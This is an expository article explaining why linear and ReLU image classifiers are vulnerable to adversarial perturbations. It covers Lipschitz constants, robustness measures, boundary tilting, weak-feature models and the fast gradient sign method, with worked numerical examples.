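# Why linear and piecewise-linear networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and the role of Lipschitz constants

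## Adversarial examples, piecewise-linear networks and Lipschitz constants: the basic ideas

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures tunes the adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights. Even when a network is accurate on ordinary test pictures, someone who has the network can compute a change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network return a different label. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) still lists this vulnerability among the major concerns in building reliable models, more than a decade after its discovery.

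### The finding and the first guess

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, such that the network gives x + r the label l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they instead minimised c|r| plus the network's loss for the label l (the penalty it incurs for answering anything else). They adjusted c by repeated trials until the network gave x + r the label l.

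This worked on every image and every network they tried. Changes averaging about 0.65% of the brightness range made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label various pictures as ostriches. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, they trained a small network that misread only 1.64% of the test digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, since random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial perturbation, caused an error rate of only 5%.

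The perturbations computed for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. When they enlarged the first network's perturbations to size 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the perturbed test digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

This seemed hard to reconcile with the networks' success on new pictures. If a network classifies 98% of unseen digits correctly, why would almost every one of them have a misclassified digit right beside it? Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples might occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling hardly ever hits, while forming a set that is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a fraction between any two numbers, yet a number drawn at random is almost never a fraction. Similarly,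 every picture could have an adversarial example next to it without any of these turning up in a test set. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they had no deep understanding of how common such inputs are.

A function with such finely scattered exceptions would have to be very jagged, so early speculation blamed the "extreme nonlinearity of deep neural networks", as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recalled in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. But in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had also attacked a linear classifier with no hidden layer, which is as smooth as a model can be. A perturbation of size 0.062 reduced its accuracy to zero, and the figure for the deep network was practically the same. (Heavy penalties on the weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but it then misread a fifth of the unperturbed test digits.) This shows that extreme nonlinearity is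 not necessary for the failure, though it does not prove that both kinds of model fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead for the linear explanation, which is that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear in a space of very many dimensions.

### Logits, margins and the size of a change

A network that classifies digits computes ten scores, called logits, one for each class. Its label for an input is the class with the highest logit. A final step usually converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit, so an attacker who wants a different label has to reduce the margin to zero.

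Papers on adversarial examples commonly measure a perturbation in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. One perturbation can be larger than another in one norm and smaller in the other. For example, changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, whereas changing one pixel by 0.9 gives 0.9 in both norms. The root-mean-square size of 0.058 reported above corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6.

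The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. For MNIST, they used a much larger ε of 0.25, because its pixels record little more than ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. The budget is a stand-in for "too small to change what the picture shows", and its value means little unless the norm and pixel scale are also given.

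The usual tool for finding an adversarial perturbation is the input gradient, the derivative of a logit, a margin or the loss with respect to each pixel. An attack uses this gradient to adjust the picture while the network stays fixed. Ordinary training instead uses derivatives with respect to the weights to fit the network to a fixed set of pictures. At each stage of adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the training pictures to make them hard for the current network, then adjusts the weights to fit the perturbed pictures.

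Resistance to chosen perturbations is a different property from resistance to blur, rain or sensor noise, so *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats adversarial robustness and corruption robustness separately. The small MNIST network of 2013, for example, resisted random noise well but had almost no resistance to chosen perturbations.

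### Networks made of linear pieces

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is active and passes z on unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. A ReLU network is non-linear only because its units switch on and off in this way.

A network with two inputs and two such units is small enough to work out by hand. Let the units be

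h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and let the output be f(x) = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1. Read f as the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2, so that the label is class 1 wherever f is positive. Once it is settled which units are active, both maxima disappear and an affine function remains, that is, a linear function plus a constant: f(x) = Ax + c.

| Active units | Where | f(x) | A | Length of A |
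|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | (1, 3) | 3.16 |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ + 1 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two crossing lines divide the plane into four wedges. Each wedge is a linear region, meaning a set of inputs on which the network is a single affine function. Neighboring pieces agree on their shared boundary. For example, the first two formulas both give 4x₁ − 1 on the line x₁ = x₂. Inside a region, the input gradient of f is A at every point.

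Depth changes nothing in the principle. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write the states of the units in each layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every other. With weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on up to the last layer, the slope on a region is the product

A = W_last · D_d · W_d ⋯ D₁ · W₁,

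where d is the number of hidden layers. When an input crosses into the next region, an entry in one of the D matrices flips and the slope can change. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality (its sum is positive, or it is not), so a region is a convex body with flat sides, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves for networks of any depth.

Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. Their example network, with six hidden units, has between three and seven regions depending on the definition. The definitions disagree because two neighbouring patterns of active units can give the same affine function. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats this as a coincidence that almost no choice of weights produces. But it also happens wherever every unit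 of a later layer is off, because switching units in earlier layers then has no effect on the output. Here a linear region always means a set of inputs that share one pattern of active units.

### Lipschitz constants

An input gradient describes how the output changes at one point. A Lipschitz constant limits the change between any two points. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define it as the supremum (the largest value, or the limit that the values approach) of the ratio

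‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of different inputs x and y. If the pairs range over the whole input space, the result is the global Lipschitz constant. If they range only over an open set around some input, it is a local one. A constant of 5 means that no change of length 0.1 can move the output by more than 0.5.

For a single affine function f(x) = Ax + c, we have f(x) − f(y) = A(x − y), so the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. In the ℓ2 norm, this is the spectral norm of A, which equals its largest singular value. When the output is one number, A is a single row and its spectral norm is the length of that row, given in the last column of the table.

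A ReLU network has many such matrices, and its global constant in the ℓ2 norm is the largest spectral norm of A over its linear regions. This is because the straight line from x to y passes through finitely many regions, and on each segment the output changes by at most the spectral norm of that region's A times the segment's length. The total change is therefore at most the largest of those norms times the distance from x to y. Two points inside the region with the largest norm reach this bound if they differ along the direction that its matrix stretches most. For the two-unit network, the global constant is √10, or about 3.16.

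Jordan and Dimakis proved a general version of this statement, which covers any pair of norms and functions with corners. *LipBaB* (2021) notes that the corners don't affect the maximum, because the steepest slope always occurs at a point where the function is differentiable. The maximum must be taken only over regions that have an interior, because a pattern of active units that occurs only at a corner also has a matrix, and that matrix need not be a slope of the function anywhere. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both units are off, and the software library PyTorch returns a slope of 2.

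The global constant can be a poor description of how a network behaves near a particular input. Around the point (0.2, 0.4), neither unit of the small network is active, so f is flat and the local constant is zero, regardless of how f behaves elsewhere. Some components have no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues point out that the sensitivity of standard self-attention, the central operation in large language models, increases without limit as its inputs grow, so only local constants make sense for it.

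Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet in their 2013 paper. They stressed that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist.

### How near and how often

Comparing networks requires a measure of their vulnerability. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines one for individual inputs. A network f is robust at x for a budget ε if every input within ℓ∞ distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The pointwise robustness ρ(f, x) is the infimum of all ε for which this fails, in other words the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The definition uses the network's own label for x, not the true label, so a useless classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust.

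In the two-unit network, both units are active at x = (1, 0.5) and f = 1.5, so the label is class 1. The slope there is (1, 3), so if the network stayed linear, lowering both inputs by δ would lower f by 4δ and bring it to zero at δ = 0.375. But f is still 0.5 at the resulting point, (0.625, 0.125), because the input has left its linear region and the first unit has switched off. Checking each region shows that f is zero or negative only where x₂ ≤ 0, so x₂ has to fall by at least 0.5. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.5 brings f exactly to zero, so the pointwise robustness is 0.5. A prediction from the input gradient is exact within the linear region but not guaranteed beyond it, so how far real networks stay close to linear around an image has to be measured.

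From the distances for many inputs Bastani and colleagues derive two figures for the network as a whole:

- The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε.
- The adversarial severity is the average pointwise robustness of those same inputs, the ones that fail at ε. Inputs that pass do not enter into it.

Despite the name, a smaller severity value is worse, because it means that the adversarial examples lie closer to the original pictures.

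Suppose that five pictures have distances of 4, 16, 19, 30 and 50 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, and that ε is 20, the value Bastani and colleagues used. Three of the five fail, so the frequency is 60% and the severity is (4 + 16 + 19) / 3 = 13. Now suppose that further training raises the second and third distances to 22 and 25 and leaves the others unchanged. Only one picture fails, so the frequency drops to 20%. The severity also drops, from 13 to 4, because the two milder failures no longer count toward the average. This counts as a deterioration, although no picture has become easier to attack. One of the networks that Bastani and colleagues retrained shows a small shift of this kind. The opposite can also happen. If the distances are 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, every picture fails, yet the severity is 18, higher than in either case above.

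Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as usually more important than severity, which they use to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. Both measures depend on ρ, but nobody can search all the surrounding inputs for a network of realistic size. Any adversarial example an attack finds is at least as far away as the nearest one, so a weak attack can overestimate ρ and underestimate the frequency, making the network look more robust than it is.

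## Why a linear classifier can be fooled by small changes, and when it cannot

The pointwise robustness of a linear classifier can be computed with a single division, whereas computing it for a large network is infeasible. This makes linear classifiers a good place to test the linear explanation, and Goodfellow and colleagues began their argument with them.

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The result is the score w·x + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The score equals the first class's logit minus the second's, so the margin is |w·x + b|. (With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to each rival class in turn, with w as the difference between two classes' weight vectors.)

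### The distance to the boundary

If an attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the score changes by w·δ, whatever x is. To flip the label, w·δ must have the opposite sign to the score and exceed the margin in magnitude. So the attacker wants the δ that moves the score furthest for its size.

The dual norm measures how far that is. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖* here, as the largest value that |w·δ| can take over all changes δ of size at most 1. Doubling δ doubles w·δ, so a change of size ε can move the score by up to ε‖w‖* and no further. The smallest change that brings the score to zero therefore has size

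|w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

and going any further in the same direction flips the label.

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures size. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input value may move independently by up to ε. The best attack moves each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Input i then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the contributions sum to ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along w, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If the budget instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the input with the largest absolute weight. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) derives all these cases from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

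A linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (0.9, −0.2) a score of 2.7 + 0.8 = 3.5. The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5. Lowering the first input by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 gives (0.4, 0.3), where the score is zero. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, and the nearest boundary point by that measure is (0.48, 0.36).

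The dual norm of w is also the Lipschitz constant of the score, as long as changes to the input are measured in the norm it is dual to. For a linear classifier, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly the pointwise robustness. This formula ignores the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the true distance larger. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the margin and the dual norm by ten but changes no label or distance. Neither number alone can therefore measure vulnerability, and much of the disagreement about linear models is about this point.

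### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues express the ℓ∞ case in terms of the number of inputs. If w has n entries with average absolute size m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the best change shifts the score by εmn. Because ε limits the change to each pixel, it doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the shift grows in proportion to n if m stays the same.

An MNIST digit has n = 784 pixels. Suppose every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel may change by ε = 0.1. Each pixel can then move the score by only 0.005, but together they can move it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the attacker chose the direction of each pixel's change by tossing a coin, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) would be 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. The two perturbations have the same size in every norm, but the first moves the score √n = 28 times as far as the random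 one typically does.

If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a score of 3.92 corresponds to 98% confidence. The chosen change reduces this to 50%, while a typical random change leaves it within about half a percentage point of 98%. This difference is a simple reason why a classifier can withstand random noise but fail under a much smaller chosen change, as the small MNIST network of 2013 did.

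Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A person looking at the perturbed digit sees a 3 with faint grey speckle. The score measures only how well the whole image lines up with w, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can affect it more than a bold one that lines up badly. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

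### Logistic regression on 3s and 7s

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives the first class the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The classifier was trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. Moving every pixel by ε = 0.25 in the direction that increased the loss raised the error rate to 99%. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, relies on a linear approximation when used on a deep network, but on a linear model no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget does more damage. Almost every digit therefore lay within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25 from the decision boundary.

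Because the worst change has a formula, it is possible to train against it directly. Let the label y be +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, so that y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Ordinary training minimises the average of

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The function ζ is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The worst change sets each pixel's shift to −yε times the sign of its weight, which lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training of the model therefore minimises the average of

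ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed has y multiplying the whole bracket. That agrees with the derivation for y = +1, but for y = −1 it turns the penalty into a bonus.)

Adversarial training resembles ℓ1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small, but it puts the ℓ1 norm inside ζ. Suppose that ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92. For a digit with y(w·x + b) = 2, the attack succeeds and the loss is ζ(1.92) = 2.06. A small increase in ε‖w‖₁ raises this loss by 0.87 times the increase. For a digit with y(w·x + b) = 10, the loss is ζ(−6.08) = 0.002, and the same increase has practically no effect. The penalty therefore fades once the model classifies a digit correctly by a wide enough margin. Weight decay penalizes large weights equally whatever the margin, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues called it more "worst case"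 than adversarial training.

With several classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more, because it penalizes the weights as if each class score could be perturbed independently. A single perturbation usually cannot align with all the weight vectors at once. In experiments on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and training stalled with over 5% error on the training digits. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but did not improve its accuracy on new digits.

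The fading is specific to the logistic loss. In linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the square of its error e, Ribeiro and Schön show that the worst ℓ∞ change turns the loss into (|e| + ε‖w‖₁)². Even a perfect prediction then has a loss of ε²‖w‖₁², so the penalty on the weights never disappears. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) finds that training on this loss closely resembles the lasso, the standard regression method with an ℓ1 penalty.

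Adversarial training can give a linear model only limited protection. Ideally, the score would be flat around every training picture and change between them, but a linear score has the same slope everywhere. If the model is too simple to fit the ordinary digits well, Goodfellow and colleagues expect adversarial training to make the fit worse.

### The score grows too

The εmn argument gives the maximum shift an attacker can cause in the score, but not the shift needed to change the predicted class. Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score w·x is also a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, w·x grows in proportion to n just as the shift does, so their ratio stays constant.

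Tanay and Griffin checked this on the 3s and 7s by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier fitted to keep the training points far from the boundary, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making 99% of the test digits fail took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The ℓ2 change was nearly seven times larger because the norm adds up over more pixels, but the root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases. The perturbed digits looked equally altered at either size.

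Interpolated pixels mostly repeat the information in their neighbours, so the experiment covers only one way of adding inputs. But it refutes the claim that a larger n is enough to make a linear model more vulnerable.

Their second example has no adversarial examples. Both classes consist of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. Suppose the weights are exactly zero and one. A white half then scores 5,000 and a black half scores 0, so the boundary lies at 2,500 and every image has a margin of 2,500. The ℓ1 norm of w is 5,000, so an attack can shift the score a lot, but the margin is large too. Dividing the margin by the norm gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5. To reach the boundary, the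 attacker has to turn the entire right half mid-grey, and a person could not tell which class that image belongs to either.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the perturbed 3s and 7s are the same kind of example as the photographs that fool deep networks. The changes to the digits are plainly visible. The weight vector looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, so adding or subtracting it makes one digit look a little more like the other. Goodfellow and colleagues had judged from a very similar picture of the weights that a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. Whether the weights resemble the digits is largely a matter of taste. But the perturbations that fool deep networks on photographs are far fainter and look like fine-grained noise, so the visible changes to MNIST digits do not explain them.

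### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different explanation, which also applies to linear models. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary that separates the classes correctly within the slice continues outside it, where the training data do little to constrain it. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the slice, it passes close to every image without misclassifying any.

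Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs. The classes lie around x₁ = −1 and x₁ = +1, and x₂ stays near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The weights (1, 0) classify the data well, and a point with x₁ = 1 is at distance 1 from the boundary. Changing the weights to (1, 100) shifts the score by only about ±0.1 on ordinary data, so hardly any labels change. But an attacker can now change the label of that point by moving x₂ by about 0.01, because the margin has stayed about the same while the dual norm of the weights has grown a hundredfold.

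Tanay and Griffin worked out how many labels change when a boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data have little variance. If the data follow a normal distribution centred on the boundary, and r is the standard deviation in that direction divided by the standard deviation in the original one, then tilting from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ relabels a share

(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

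of the data. In their example, r is 0.001 and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle, that is, from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the data receive a different label. The typical distance to the boundary, meanwhile, shrinks by the factor cos 81° / cos 9°, to about a sixth of what it was. An ordinary accuracy test would barely register this tilt.

Tanay and Griffin measure how far a boundary leans by comparing it with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. This classifier's weight vector points from one average to the other, and the deviation angle is the angle between it and the weight vector of the classifier under study. They chose this reference because of how strictly they define a classifier with no adversarial examples. Their definition uses reflection, which moves an image through the boundary to the nearest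 point with exactly the opposite score. The reflections of one class must be members of the other, so that crossing the boundary changes what the image shows. Reflection must then carry one class average onto the other, so only the nearest-centroid boundary can qualify. The half-noise images satisfy the definition, because reflecting a black half gives a white half.

A linear model can be fooled by barely visible changes if it overfits. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. An SVM with regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every quirk of its training set) had a deviation angle of 3% of a right angle. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the training images, including the meaningless ones, and the angle rose to 97%. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and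 looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

The same thing happened with the 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin relaxed the regularisation in seven steps, the deviation angle rose from about 5% to 92% of a right angle. The error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. Tilting the boundary away from that of the nearest-centroid classifier improved accuracy up to that point, but further tilting was towards directions of low variance and improved only the fit to the training digits.

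Regularisation doesn't help if the penalty applies to the wrong quantities. In another test, Tanay and Griffin first whitened the digits, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them. The regularised SVM misread only 1.5% of the test digits, yet a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the original pixels could flip a label. This is an extreme case, because a classifier this fragile would also fail under random noise. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a non-linear form of tilting might also explain the vulnerability of deep networks, but their experiments on linear models could not establish this.

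### When extra inputs matter

Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they assume different things about how the margin changes as n grows. In the table below, every weight has magnitude 0.05, so ‖w‖₁ is 39.2 for a 28 × 28 image and 2,000 for a 200 × 200 image. Distances to the boundary are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

| As inputs are added | Margin at n = 784 | Margin at n = 40,000 | Distance at n = 784 | Distance at n = 40,000 |
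|---|---|---|---|---|
| The margin grows with n | 3.92 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The margin stays fixed | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| The signal spreads thinly, at 99.9% accuracy | 4.2 | 30 | 0.107 | 0.015 |

The enlarged digits and the half-noise images belong in the first row. Each new pixel carries as much information as the old ones, so it increases both the margin and the amount an attacker can shift the classifier's output. Tanay and Griffin's objection therefore holds in these cases.

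Giving weight to inputs that don't help tell the classes apart leaves a classifier's margin unchanged. Overfitted models do this because, with limited data, some useless inputs correlate with the label by chance. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies a case where the true label depends on a score with known weights w⋆ and the model has learned slightly different weights ŵ. An attack is called consistent if it flips the model's label without changing the true score. Such an attack must be perpendicular to w⋆, so it can exploit only the component of ŵ that is also perpendicular to w⋆. When perturbations are limited to an ℓ2 length of ε, a consistent attack exists if and only if ε times the length of that component is at least the model's margin.

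They then let the inputs be random vectors of length about 1, which keeps the typical score constant as n grows. Suppose the correlation between the model's weights and the true weights is 0.99, which corresponds to an error rate of about 4.5%, and the attacker may change an input by a tenth of its length. By their formula, a consistent attack exists for about 11% of inputs when n is 100 and for about 84% when n is 10,000. As n grows further, the share approaches 100%, unless the model's weights align perfectly with the true ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds here for attacks that leave the input's true class unchanged. The result assumes that the correlation stays at 0.99 as n grows, although more training data would normally improve it.

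### A signal spread over many weak features

The case in the third row of the table can arise without overfitting or a mistake in the weights. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

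With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, guessing the label from the sign of a single weak feature gives only 51.2% accuracy. But the average of all 10,000 features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. That mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of the feature's standard deviation, the mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. With only nine features, each would need a mean of 1 to give the same original accuracy, and the attacker would have to shift each by 2 to do the same damage. At a given accuracy, the required shift falls as 1/√n. This is because the margin of the summed features grows only as √n, while the effect of a fixed shift to every feature grows as n. This is the strongest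 part of the original argument about dimension, because the weights are sensible and the features do help classification.

It is less clear that linearity is to blame. Tsipras and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any classifier on these data, linear or not. If the attacker can shift each feature by 2η or more, a classifier with accuracy of at least 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy cannot exceed 19% under attack, and one with 96% cannot exceed 76%.

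The proof uses inputs where x₁ and the weak features indicate different classes. In 5% of cases x₁ indicates the wrong class, so a classifier with more than 95% accuracy must rely on the weak features when the two conflict. The attack takes an ordinary input, in which x₁ is right, and shifts the weak features until they look like those of the other class. The result is indistinguishable from an input of the other class in which x₁ is wrong, so the classifier again relies on the weak features and misclassifies the input.

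A linear classifier can avoid this vulnerability by ignoring the weak features. Relying on x₁ alone gives 95% accuracy, and no attack with a budget below 1 can reduce it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear SVM finds this solution when p is at most 97.5% and η is at least 4/√d. Under the same conditions, ordinary training produces more than 99% accuracy on normal inputs and less than 1% under attack. Both models are linear, so the difference comes from whether training rewards the last few percentage points of accuracy on normal inputs.

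These data also show that the deviation angle can miss a vulnerability. Without x₁, the classifier that averages the weak features is the nearest-centroid classifier, so its deviation angle is zero. Reflecting one class through the boundary gives the distribution of the other, so by Tanay and Griffin's strict definition this classifier has no adversarial examples. Yet a shift of 0.06 per feature makes it wrong 99.9% of the time. They would answer that the shifted input now belongs to the other class, which is numerically true. Whether it still counts as an adversarial example depends on whether a person would notice the change. The shift has an ℓ2 length of 6, while the random variation within a class has a typical length of 100.

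Experiments on MNIST suggest that this model applies at least partly to real images. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gives weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignores them. They also obtained a robust classifier by ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels. As they included more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell, as the model predicts. If separately trained classifiers rely on the same weakly correlated features, that could help explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

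The idea of useful but fragile features has since become a separate explanation of adversarial examples, mainly through work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) agrees that high dimension is the cause but rejects the fragile-features explanation, partly because accepting that a model relies on features people cannot see means giving up on machine vision that works like human vision.

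The effect of adding features also depends on the norm used to measure the attack. Ribeiro and Schön built a regression version with m weak features, in which the best predictor gives each a weight of 1/√m. Its ordinary squared error is 1/m, which approaches zero as features are added. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is √m, so the error under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size grows at least in proportion to m. Part of this growth occurs because their setup keeps the overall length of the input constant, so each feature gets smaller as m grows while the attacker can still change each one by the same amount. The error does not grow this way under an ℓ2 attack, because the ℓ2 norm of the weights stays at 1. In another of their examples, where the model learned its weights from data, adding features beyond the number of training points made the predictor steadily easier to attack in the ℓ∞ norm and steadily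 harder in ℓ2.

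## From linear classifiers to ReLU networks: the fast gradient sign method

For a linear classifier, the signs of the weights give the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget. A deep network has no single weight vector, because its slope changes from one linear region to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks used in practice are still close enough to linear that an attack that assumes a constant slope should work on them, although in principle the changes in slope could defeat any such attack.

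Their reason is that people design networks to be easy to train. Training passes derivatives back through many layers, and a unit whose output has levelled off passes back almost nothing, so designers prefer units that rarely level off. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, and a maxout unit always outputs one of its weighted sums. Long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which process sequences such as text, carry a stored value forward largely by addition. Even sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens at both ends, need careful tuning to stay mostly on the steep, nearly straight part in the middle.

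This argument has a gap, because units that are each piecewise linear can combine into a function that is far from linear. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, state the hypothesis as the claim that networks are approximately linear over large regions of the input space. They draw two predictions from it, that adversarial examples should be common and that algorithms should be able to find them with little computation. The second prediction is more distinctive, because purely geometric arguments can show that most points in a high-dimensional space lie near a decision boundary, but they do not explain why it takes so little computation to find a perturbation that crosses it.

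### One step in the direction of the signs

Let J(x, y) be the network's loss for an image x with true label y, and let g be the derivative of J with respect to the pixels. For a small change η,

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·η.

The right-hand side is linear in η, with g in the place of a weight vector. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the change that raises it most is therefore

η = ε sign(g),

and the predicted increase is ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, also gives g, so the attack needs one pass forwards and one pass backwards through the network. The attack of 2013 had to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

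The loss gradient is a blend of the gradients that push towards each wrong class. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, then

g = Σ pₖ (∇zₖ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes k,

where zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability. The likeliest wrong classes dominate the sum. With only two classes, g points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of the true class's lead.

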